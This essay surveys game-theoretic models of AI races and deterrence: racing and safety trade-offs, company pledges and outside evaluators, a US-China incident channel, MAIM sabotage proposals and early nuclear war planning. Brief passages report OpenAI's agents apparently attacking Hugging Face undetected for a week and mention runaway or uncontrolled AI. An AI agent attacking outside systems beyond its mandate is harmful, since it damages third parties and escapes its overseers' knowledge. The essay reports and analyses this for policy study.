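When all capabilities are public, the stronger team always wins, but it has to cut its safety far enough that the second team sees no point in trying to overtake it. The highest safety level it can maintain is its lead divided by *e*. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of only 0.3, while a lead of 1 or more allows complete safety. Averaged over all possible leads, the risk is 42 percent.

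More information makes this race more dangerous. A team that doesn't know how close the race is weighs the average benefit of cutting corners, which is too small to justify the risk when µ is 2. If it learns that a rival is just behind, it has more reason to cut corners because doing so may decide the race. Learning that the rival is far behind should make a team more careful, but in this example both teams were already as careful as possible.

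Less enmity lowers the risk in every case. Halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 33 to 19 percent with private information and from 42 to 23 percent with public information. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommended building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams. They also suggested that teams sometimes keep their capabilities secret, but admitted that secrecy makes trust harder to build.

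### Later models

The advice about secrecy depends heavily on how much a small lead improves a competitor's chance of winning. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) varied this assumption in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, which studies states that compete over a dangerous military technology. They found that public information is usually safer than private information, because states that discover a wide gap compete less. The exception is a race in which a small lead almost guarantees victory. The 2013 model is the extreme case of such a race, because the highest score always wins.

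In a thread titled *ai arms race* on the forum LessWrong, a reader questioned another assumption, suggesting that developers may need some safety to build an AI that works in the real world at all. If so, the most reckless team could lose the race as well as endanger everyone.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) models when states deploy a risky technology instead of waiting until they understand it better. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, that state holds back unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the trailing state is fairly close, it cuts corners to gamble for an advantage, and the shared risk falls if it draws level. A state slightly behind a bitter enemy can therefore be more dangerous than an equal, although Hatz summarizes the work as a warning about closely matched competitors.

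They also found that making a technology safer can increase the total risk, because people respond by taking more chances. Suppose a state counts a disaster as a loss of 100, and the most powerful version of a weapon as a gain of 20 over a cautious version. The powerful version has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster and the cautious one 5 percent. The extra risk adds 25 to the expected loss, so the state chooses the cautious version. If researchers then reduce the powerful version's risk to 15 percent, the extra risk adds only 10. The state switches, and the chance of disaster rises from 5 to 15 percent. Researchers would have to get the powerful version's risk below 5 percent to make everyone safer. This is a reason to ask how developers will respond to a safety improvement, though the question matters less if they were already deploying the riskiest version.

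Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, studied a pact in which the leader shares some of its knowledge and the laggard, in return, stays out of one type of technology. They found that such a pact can sometimes hold without an outside enforcer, because each side does better by keeping it than by breaking it. Other proposals would restrain rivals by threatening sabotage.

### When mutual restraint holds

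Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, asked what would make companies restrain themselves. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. They started from a definition of a collective action problem that goes back to Schelling, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each expects to do better by defecting. Here cooperating means investing enough in safety, and companies that do so can still compete on everything else.

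The paper uses letters for the payoffs, but this table uses numbers to make the argument easier to follow. The first number in each cell is company A's payoff, and the second is company B's.

| | B is careful | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 8, 8 | 0, 10 |
| **A cuts corners** | 10, 0 | 3, 3 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If B is careful, A gets 10 by cutting corners and only 8 by being careful. If B cuts corners, A gets 3 by doing the same and 0 by being careful. B faces the same choice, so both cut corners and each gets 3, though each would have gotten 8 if both had been careful. Trust doesn't help, because even if A were certain that B would be careful, A would still get more by cutting corners.

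If customers buy less from a company that is visibly less careful than its rival, and this lowers that company's payoff from 10 to 6, the game becomes a stag hunt. The name comes from two hunters who can catch a stag together but may each be tempted to leave and catch a hare alone. Neither company gains by changing course alone when both are careful or when both cut corners, so mutual restraint can last once it exists but may never begin.

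Whether A should be careful depends on how much it trusts B. If A thinks there is a probability *p* that B will be careful, being careful is worth 8*p* to A and cutting corners is worth 6*p* + 3(1 − *p*). Being careful is therefore better if *p* is above 60 percent. If A could also react quickly to a careless rival, so that being careful alone was worth 2 instead of 0, the threshold would fall to one third.

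Askell and colleagues list five things that make two companies more likely to cooperate: more trust, a greater benefit when both are careful, a smaller loss from being careful alone, a smaller gain from cutting corners alone, and a worse result when both cut corners. Liability law, regulation and well-informed customers change these gains and losses from outside the industry, and Askell and colleagues think this is the most plausible reason drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety. Repeated dealings also help, because a company that cheats can expect retaliation later.

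Making the result of mutual carelessness worse can, however, reverse the effect of trust. If each 3 in the original table becomes −5, because a careless race is likely to end in catastrophe, A wants to be careful if it expects B to cut corners, but to cut corners if it expects B to be careful. This is a contest of nerve like that between Schelling's two climbers, in which more trust makes a company less careful. Askell and colleagues exclude games of this kind from their claims about trust, but people who think a careless race would be catastrophic for everyone may well be describing one.

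### Do the models assume their conclusions?

A two-by-two table can produce either restraint or a race, depending on the numbers chosen. Nobody has measured the 10 in the table, or µ in the 2013 model. A company's gain from cutting corners depends on its customers, its investors, the law and its managers' beliefs about their rivals. A theory of AI races should explain these factors instead of assuming them.

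Askell and colleagues concede that being first may bring no advantage, since companies that enter a market later can learn from the leader. They describe their paper as an analysis of more pessimistic scenarios, not a prediction, and warn that treating companies as driven only by profit can be self-fulfilling. Armstrong and colleagues list several ways to refine their model but think the simple version gives useful insights.

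This defense works better for the 2019 paper than for the 2013 one. Askell and colleagues spend much of their paper explaining what shapes the payoffs, such as how little customers know about the safety of AI systems, and their table is useful mainly for showing which payoff a policy has to change. The percentages in the 2013 model mean very little without an estimate of µ, and the model's most surprising result can reverse when a small lead is less decisive.

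### Promises to pause

The obvious way for an AI developer to show restraint is to promise to stop development. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards, until Anthropic dropped it from the version that took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

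Only Anthropic's reputation had bound it to the pledge. The company had written the policy and could rewrite it, so it had not made a commitment in Schelling's sense, which requires giving up the option to retreat. Outsiders would also have struggled to spot a breach, because much of the evidence about whether the safeguards were adequate was inside the company. They could see the repeal only because Anthropic publishes the policy.

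The new condition resembles the 2013 model with public capabilities, in which a leader can be careful in proportion to its lead. The condition protects Anthropic from being the only company to pause, but it means that rivals can't count on Anthropic to pause when the race is close, which is when the danger is greatest in the model.

OpenAI made a different conditional promise in 2018, which Askell and colleagues quote. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it instead. Keeping this promise would end the race between the two leaders, but OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is close enough and has the right values.

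### Promises to let others look

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed three steps in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026): outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step, the only one it could take alone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September to match that commitment.

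In the table's terms, a company that lets in evaluators loses little if its rivals don't follow. Access for evaluators also gives the rivals some evidence that the company is careful, but it does not oblige the company to slow down. Breaking a pledge to let evaluators in is easier to see than breaking the pause pledge, since evaluators would know if a company shut them out and could tell the public.

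How much outside evaluators could see depends on their access. Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deceptive behavior, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders who test only the finished model test too late. Some of the worst problems may arise while a company is using a model internally, and Apollo thinks such tests could not have caught the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face in July. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that embedding evaluators may achieve little if they have too few resources or their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. The point about timing is sound, though Apollo had an interest in the conclusion because it hoped to do this work itself.

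Both companies have since taken steps to keep their promises. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. The 2013 model suggests some caution about what evaluators publish, because a report on how capable a company's models are may show its rivals that the race is close. A report that the company's precautions work may instead reassure them.

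OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under a White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz suspects the company is retreating to the weaker promise, though he hopes this first phase will lead to more.

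Employees can also see breaches that outsiders miss. In July 2026 employees published a letter of their own, "Pacing the Frontier". Such a letter can't bind an employer, but its signers may be well placed to notice when the employer breaks a pledge. It is less clear whether they can safely report it. According to a CNBC report reprinted in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this.

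The accord that OpenAI cited is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026) reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The auditors would be the first to see a breach, but the same CNBC report found that nobody had settled who would pay them, how much access they would have or whom they would report to.

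Voluntary schemes sometimes work. Askell and colleagues compare two American examples: the nuclear power industry's own inspection body and the chemical industry's Responsible Care program. The nuclear body has a better reputation, and they suggest this may be because a federal regulator monitors it and can impose real penalties. The accord looks more like Responsible Care so far. It has produced some contracts with assessors, but a company that ignores their findings faces little beyond bad publicity.

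### The US-China incident channel

In September 2026 the United States and China also agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. Both governments' statements appear in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) and are nearly identical, except that the American one uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the Chinese one uses "AI".

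The agreement sets no limits on what either country may build. Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz, of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, would probably count it as a confidence-building measure, a step that reduces risk through openness and cooperation. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), they explain why actual limits would be harder. Inspectors under a 1987 treaty measured neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Nobody has a comparable test that shows in advance whether an AI system will do harm.

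A channel needs no such test, because a government that sends an urgent message knows whether it gets an answer. The harder case is a government that says nothing about an incident of its own. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asked whether the text defines an "incident" and who sits at each end. Without a definition, a government that kept quiet about a stolen model or a runaway agent could say the event didn't count.

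Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more communication on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this, so the two sides could later disagree about what they agreed. Neither account reports that the incident channel has started working. Three days before the meeting, the United States had issued new rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips, roughly the opposite of the exchange that Stafford and Trager proposed. Xi and Trump expect to meet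 again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

The model for such a channel is the hotline of 1963, a teletype link between Washington and Moscow. The two governments set it up after the Cuban missile crisis, during which messages between their leaders sometimes took hours to arrive. It had a known office at each end and a simple purpose, though it didn't limit anyone's weapons either. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, President Lyndon Johnson used it to tell Soviet leaders that American planes in the Mediterranean were going to investigate an attack on the USS *Liberty*, so that nobody would mistake the flight for an attack on Egypt.

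Johnson could say this because he knew where his planes were going. A government may not know what a private company's AI agents are doing, and the company may not know either. Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, thinks an AI hotline would be a step in the right direction, but says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that an intrusion by AI agents was not a deliberate attack. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. If the target had been in China, American officials could not have given Beijing a reliable explanation until a week after the attack ended.

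## Deterring a bid for superintelligence by threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) introduced Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal in which governments would sabotage AI projects they fear. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. They expect the threat of sabotage to stop any state from bidding for sole control of superintelligence. No other proposal applies nuclear theory to AI so directly. MAIM is modeled on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the condition in which neither nuclear power can attack the other without being destroyed in return.

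The argument depends on five conditions. States must fear that a rival with superintelligence could dominate them. They must be able to detect the rival's project in advance and to disable it. The rival must believe that they would carry out the sabotage. Finally, the attacks must not escalate into a general war.

Hendrycks and his co-authors describe an escalation ladder of possible attacks. It starts with covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run, and moves to open cyberattacks on a data center's cooling system or a nearby power plant, then missiles, and finally threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI. They doubt that a state could protect itself from these attacks. Burying a very large data center could take three to five times as long as building one above ground, and hackers and disloyal employees could still sabotage it.

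*Superintelligence Strategy* also suggests ways to keep this deterrence stable. States should say which projects they would consider intolerable, set out in advance how they would escalate, build data centers far from cities and accept inspections. The paper cites Cold War precedents. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the superpowers limited their missile defenses, which left each exposed to the other's retaliation. Under Open Skies, states let foreign observation planes fly over their territory.

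### What carries over from nuclear deterrence

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted act | A nuclear attack | A bid for AI dominance |
| Response | Retaliation after the attack | Sabotage before the bid succeeds |
| What must stay exposed | Cities | AI projects |
| What must survive | Enough weapons to retaliate | No direct counterpart |
| Sign that it is time to act | Missiles in flight | A judgment about a rival's research |
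| Penalty | Ruin of the attacker's country | Loss or delay of the project |

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney list seven features that make MAD work. They find four missing from MAIM: a clear red line, a visible attack, a known attacker and a shared understanding of the rules. They call the other three uncertain: whether the means of retaliation survive, whether retaliation succeeds, and whether the technology stays under its owner's control.

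Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that some of these tests don't apply. They describe MAIM as preemption and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. A state that strikes first doesn't need weapons that can survive an attack, and it can disable a project without anyone learning who did it. This is a good answer on the survival of weapons, but by giving up retaliation, they also give up the threat of a penalty far larger than any possible gain, which made MAD so forceful.

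*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a RAND commentary from the same month as the original paper, pointed to this weakness. A state loses about as much by stopping its AI program as by having its rivals destroy it, so the threat gives it little reason to stop.

Suppose a state values winning at 100 and its program costs 10. If it would lose only the program's cost when sabotaged, an attempt is worth 100(1 − *q*) − 10, where *q* is the chance that sabotage stops it. The state should give up only if *q* is above 90 percent. If it also expects its rival to win if it does not win itself, and counts that as a loss of 100, *q* has to exceed 95 percent. In the first case, a penalty of 50 for a failed attempt, such as damage to its power grid, would lower the threshold from 90 to 60 percent.

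Theorists call the first kind of threat deterrence by denial and the second deterrence by punishment. David Abecassis applied the distinction to MAIM in *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by MIRI, a nonprofit that favors stopping the development of advanced AI. He thinks denial is usually more stable, but only if it makes the bid almost certain to fail. Otherwise, MAIM has to rely on punishment, which makes a wider war more likely.

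### Would a lead be decisive?

The prize for a successful bid may be smaller than 100. Wildeford and Delaney note that China was only about six months behind the United States and that AI had been advancing at a pace others could follow. China could probably also steal a finished American model. A country whose nuclear forces survived could still retaliate against an opponent with better AI.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the gap could widen very quickly during an "intelligence recursion", their term for AI systems doing AI research without human help. A few months' lead at the start might become an overwhelming advantage by the end. Several AI companies are planning for something like this, and a government can't base its security on the hope that they are wrong.

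On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment discussed whether such an advantage would overcome nuclear weapons. They see three ways to defeat a secure second strike: destroy every weapon at once, cut the communications that leaders would use to order retaliation, or build defenses that stop the missiles. An attacker would need extraordinary confidence that any of these would work. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed even one submarine would still face devastating retaliation. The US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines for periods between the 1960s and the 1980s, but no president risked a first strike on the assumption that it had found them all. Lalwani concedes that a very fast takeoff in AI could change the calculation.

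MAIM doesn't depend on the advantage being real, since leaders will act if they fear it. Hendrycks and Khoja seem right that intelligence agencies would take the possibility seriously, because spying on a rival's technology and preparing to disrupt it are already their job. But if the advantage isn't real, a government might risk war to prevent domination that would never have happened.

### Seeing a rival's project

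Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that both governments would often misjudge how close the other was. They would mostly watch chips, computing power and data centers, but better algorithms can matter just as much. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model that needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors. A breakthrough could also come faster than spies can report it, and the work is spread over many laboratories and sites. Espionage meant to steady the rivalry may also speed it up, because spies who can measure a rival's progress can often steal its discoveries.

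Missing a real bid for superintelligence or mistaking a harmless project for one could be disastrous. Arnold imagines China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and the United States mistaking this for a bid. Even good analysts would make many such mistakes if real bids are rare. Suppose 10 of 200 large projects are real bids, and analysts recognize 90 percent of those but misjudge 10 percent of the ordinary projects. They would flag 9 real bids and 19 harmless projects, so about two-thirds of their warnings would be false.

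Arnold also describes a spiral. If one side thinks the other is about to sabotage it, it has a reason to attack first, and the other side knows this.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They add that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. The second point is fair, and it means that MAIM did not create the danger, but a deterrent still has to work when visibility is poor.

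Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand them. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

Where to draw the red line is also disputed. Hendrycks's example is thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. Abecassis objects that this is very late to react, and that developers will get there gradually. If AI does half of a laboratory's research one year and 70 percent the next, no month is the obvious time to attack. He would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers. Outsiders can observe both, but this earlier line means giving up or delaying some of the benefits of AI.

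Hendrycks and Khoja think a red line can be useful even if it is vague. American generals have hinted that they might answer a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have never said exactly how devastating it would have to be, and no enemy has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. The comparison with AI is imperfect because a state may not know whether its rival has crossed the line. If the grid went down, everyone would notice, and only the response would be in doubt.

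### Stopping a project

Sabotage also has to work, but developers track a model's performance closely during training and can return to an earlier saved copy if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the machines it could have reached, according to Abecassis. In tabletop exercises he had seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other in secret, and both carried on at a slower pace. Wildeford and Delaney add that a state can rebuild a destroyed data center or spread its training over many sites.

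Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the most advanced projects are unusually vulnerable at present. These projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and hot to move underground easily. Security at most laboratories is poor, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. This reply may be right about the present but wrong about the decisive moment, because a state that believes it is close to superintelligence will have more reason to guard and disperse its project than anyone has today. Even an attack with an 80 percent chance of success, which would be remarkably high for sabotage, would fall short of the 90 percent in the example.

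MAIM's proponents fall back on the claim that it can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. If it hardened its project and refused all talks, others would at least know its intentions. This is a reasonable case for making sabotage possible, but it claims less than deterrence does. The proponents still believe that in practice no state would make a bid regardless of the consequences if it expected sabotage in response.

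### Sending the message

A state that threatens sabotage has to consider how its target would retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear retaliation. A threat to launch missiles at a data center will also sound like a bluff if most people regard training an AI as normal business and such a strike as an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect opinion to change as governments grasp the stakes, just as it changed on MAD, which would have sounded absurd in 1930.

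Hendrycks and his co-authors claim that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers. Abecassis asks why, then, states restrict exports but do not already threaten or sabotage each other's AI projects. Perhaps nobody has come close enough to superintelligence to provoke an attack, or perhaps the attacks are secret. Neither explanation is much evidence that deterrence is working.

Hendrycks and Khoja advise states to use "escalating interventions to communicate rising discomfort" and to show that they are willing to go further. American planners used graduated pressure on North Vietnam for much the same purpose, but they misjudged how much its leaders cared about the outcome. A state that thinks its survival depends on superintelligence may care at least as much.

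This advice is also in tension with the claim that MAIM works even if nobody knows who carried out the sabotage. An anonymous attack can delay a project, but the owner won't know whose demands to meet. If a training run fails for no clear reason, the owner may even blame a software error. Covert sabotage is therefore the option least likely to start a war, but also the worst way to send a message. A missile strike would send a much clearer message, at the risk of starting a war. Schelling's climbers face the same difficulty, since the safest steps on the slope put little pressure on the other climber.

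### A game in which both sides sabotage

Philip Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), written for RAND, models the same rivalry with formal games. It starts with a prisoner's dilemma that the United States and China play once. Both economies grow faster if both countries cooperate than if both sabotage, but each country does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. The growth rates below are invented to illustrate this structure. The first number in each cell is American growth in percent, and the second is Chinese.

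| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **US cooperates** | 6, 6 | 1, 7 |
| **US sabotages** | 7, 1 | 2, 2 |

Both countries therefore sabotage, and each ends up with 2. Hendrycks and his co-authors hope that under MAIM the threat of sabotage will make sabotage unnecessary, but in Root's game both countries carry it out, somewhat like the players in the exercises that Abecassis watched.

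Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might bring, lets the players meet repeatedly, and finally allows preemptive strikes. Each addition makes the rivalry less stable, even though repeated dealings usually help people cooperate. In the table, a country that sabotages a cooperative rival gains 1 point at once but loses 4 points in every later round once the rival retaliates, so a patient country should hold back. Wonder weapons may be one reason it doesn't. If sabotage helps a country get a weapon that ends the contest, there may be no later rounds in which the rival can retaliate.

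Root's last version, however, includes shared risks that build up over time, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous AI and systems that pursue the wrong goals, and he finds that these could make cooperation rational. Suppose that sabotage by either side pushes both into a hastier and more secretive race, which lowers each side's payoff by 3 points. A lone saboteur now gets 4 instead of 7, less than the 6 it would get by cooperating. But if the other side sabotages, sabotaging in return still gives −1, while cooperating gives −2. The dilemma has become a stag hunt, like the one between AI companies, and cooperation can last.

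Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, found a similar condition, that cooperation can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. In the table, that advantage is 1, so any shared harm above 1 is enough. This depends on cooperation lowering the shared risk. If the risk were the same whatever the two countries did, it would lower every number equally and change neither country's choice.

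### The suicide region

David Tan, a finance scholar, built a model around that last possibility. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies two players who are close to deploying AGI. The first to deploy is the leader, and the other is the follower. *V* is the value of AGI, π is the chance that it is safe, *D* is each player's loss if it isn't, *I* is the leader's cost, and *S* is the share of the value that the follower still gets. The payoffs are:

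- Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

Each player prefers to lead once the first payoff is larger than the second. The catastrophe term, (1 − π)*D*, is the same in both, so it cancels when Tan sets them equal. This gives the value of AGI at which the players start to race:

*V* = *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)π)

The size of the catastrophe doesn't appear in it. It does appear in the value at which deploying AGI breaks even:

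*V* = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)π)

Tan calls the range between the two values the suicide region, where players deploy AGI even though they expect to lose by it. With *I* = 40, π = 0.8, *D* = 1,000 and *S* = 0, the players race once AGI is worth 50, but deploying it breaks even only at 300. If AGI is worth 100, the leader expects to lose 160 and the follower 200, so each would rather lead. Raising *D* to 5,000 moves the break-even value to 1,300 but leaves the racing value at 50, so a worse catastrophe widens the region without making the players less willing to race.

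Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a secure second strike makes waiting safe. A country that waits keeps the status quo, worth 0, because its opponent is afraid to attack it. The risk of catastrophe therefore counts only against striking, and the value needed to justify a first strike is (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π, where π is now the chance of disarming the enemy completely. This value rises with *D* and becomes very large when a secure second strike brings π close to zero. In the AGI race, waiting does not protect a country from catastrophe, because the follower suffers the leader's accident too.

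The result depends almost entirely on what goes into the follower's payoff. Tan assumes that if one player waits, the other deploys, with the same chance of disaster. If both waited, each would get about 0 rather than losing 160. So the model shows what happens in a race that neither side can stop, but it doesn't show that such a race was unavoidable. Tan acknowledges this and contrasts his model with that of Abraham and colleagues, whose players choose between racing and restraint before the race begins. If both models are right, the two sides have to agree on restraint by then.

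Tan's model also assumes that the winner takes nearly everything. In the example, the suicide region disappears if the follower is guaranteed about 45 percent of the value, so he recommends sharing the prize. His other remedy is to make the leader alone liable for both players' combined losses in a disaster. He admits that nobody could collect after an existential catastrophe, but thinks liability could still deter careless deployment.

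Tan expects that smaller disasters would not slow the race, because the prize would be as attractive as before. But his formula gives slightly more reason for hope, since the racing value would double from 50 to 100 if a disaster persuaded both players that π was 0.4 instead of 0.8.

Differences in belief make things worse. A player who thinks its own AGI is safer than its rival's has an extra incentive to deploy first, equal to *D* times the difference in safety, so the more it fears a catastrophe, the stronger this incentive becomes. If it puts its own chance of success at 80 percent and its rival's at 70, the extra incentive is 100, which is more than the whole cost of deployment. It would then deploy first even if AGI were worth nothing to it.

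Tan's players can only deploy or wait. Under MAIM, a follower can also disable its rival's project, if it has the means. Even a delay may help, because in Tan's model the chance of a safe AGI rises with time spent on safety research. If that chance is 55 percent after four years, it is about 80 percent after eight. This supports Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that MAIM can help without stopping superintelligence, provided that the developers keep working on safety while they repair the damage.

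### Riding out the transition

David Frelinger and Karl Mueller, who had also worked on RAND's commentary on MAIM, draw almost the opposite lesson from the Cold War in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026). In nuclear jargon, to ride out an attack is to absorb it and still be able to respond. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI ecosystem more resilient and to develop ways of countering an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. Under their strategy, the United States should be able to avoid disaster whichever way the race to AGI goes, and its leaders should keep as many options as possible. The strategy does not aim to win the race or slow it down.

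Others at RAND make related arguments. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, prefers mutual restraint, assurance and resilience to threats of preventive war. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that resilience can even be a competitive advantage, because a country's long-run success depends on its gains from AI minus its losses from accidents, misuse and disruption.

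Nuclear theory can support both kinds of advice because, under MAD, each side protected its weapons so that it could retaliate and left its cities exposed so that the other side's retaliation would hurt. Wohlstetter's work on bomber bases was about protecting weapons, and the ABM Treaty kept cities exposed. A strategist could recommend both at once because weapons and cities are separate targets.

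Researchers disagree about whether AI data centers should be left vulnerable to attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors treat a data center like a city under the ABM Treaty, which should stay vulnerable so that its owner can be deterred. Frelinger and Mueller treat the AI ecosystem more like a bomber force, which is less tempting to attack if it can survive a strike. Moving a data center underground is therefore a provocation under MAIM but a sensible precaution under a strategy of resilience.

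MAIM is mainly a defense against a rival that succeeds, while resilience guards against the conflict that a race may cause. Suppose that a state would lose 100 if a rival became dominant, and that sabotage would certainly prevent this but carries a 30 percent chance of a war in which the state would lose 200. The expected loss from sabotage is 60, so it makes sense only if the state thinks its rival's project is more than 60 percent likely to bring dominance. If better defenses cut the loss from a rival's dominance to 50, sabotage no longer makes sense even if the state is certain that the project will succeed.

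Resilience can therefore remove much of a state's reason to attack, but only if the state can survive its rival's success. If superintelligence really allows one country to disarm all the others, resilience will not protect them. It also helps little if an AI escapes everyone's control, because that catastrophe would reach everyone, however careful they had been, as in Tan's model.

Resilience may alarm a rival as well. If the United States hardens its data centers, Chinese officials can't easily tell whether it is preparing to survive an attack or to protect its own bid for superintelligence from sabotage. A state could avoid some of this suspicion by protecting its nuclear command, power grid and hospitals first, while leaving its largest AI training sites where others can see and reach them. This would satisfy part of each strategy, but Frelinger and Mueller want the AI ecosystem itself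 to be resilient. The more the United States protects its most advanced projects, the less China could rely on sabotage to stop them.

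## How far the strategists changed nuclear policy

Proposals such as MAIM matter only if governments act on them. The nuclear strategists' record gives some idea of how often that happens, because declassified documents now show much of what the United States planned, bought and signed while they were advising it. They had surprisingly little success in changing policy on one of their favorite subjects, how to keep a nuclear war limited.

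### The first war plan

The first Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP-62), the American plan for nuclear war, took effect on 1 April 1961. If the United States had warning of a Soviet attack and struck first with its full force, it would have sent more than 3,200 nuclear weapons against 1,060 targets in the Soviet Union, China and allied countries (Burr 2004, *The Creation of SIOP-62*). If the Soviets struck first, the American forces on high alert would have sent 1,706 weapons against 725 targets.

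In June 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff estimated that a full U.S. strike would kill 54 percent of the Soviet population, or 108 million people, along with 104 million Chinese, according to Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011). The two Soviet figures are inconsistent, since 108 million was only half of the population that the Chiefs assumed. Fred Kaplan, who took notes on Navy records before the Navy closed them again, gives a higher total of 285 million dead in the two countries. Even a first strike would not have made the United States safe, because the Chiefs expected it to severely damage only 42 percent of the Soviet Union's strategic attack forces.

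Schelling wanted a coercer to keep power in reserve, but SIOP-62 held back very little. Its 16 options differed in how long the forces had to prepare, from immediate launch to 28 hours, not in what they would attack. General David Shoup, the head of the Marine Corps, asked what would happen if China was not in the war. General Thomas Power, who directed the planning, reportedly hoped that nobody would think of leaving China out, "because it would really screw up the plan".

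Much of the destruction in the plan came from the planners' rules. They wanted a 90 percent chance of severe damage to each nuclear target, and raising the chance that high takes many more weapons. If one weapon has a 68 percent chance of destroying a target, two have a 90 percent chance and four have a 99 percent chance. Herbert York, the Pentagon's research director, said in a February 1961 briefing that lowering the goal from 90 to 70 percent would halve the force the plan required, and raising it to 99 percent would double it. The planners also counted only blast damage and ignored fire and radiation. Their rules called for three 80-kiloton weapons on a city like Nagasaki, although a single 22-kiloton bomb had destroyed much of Nagasaki itself.

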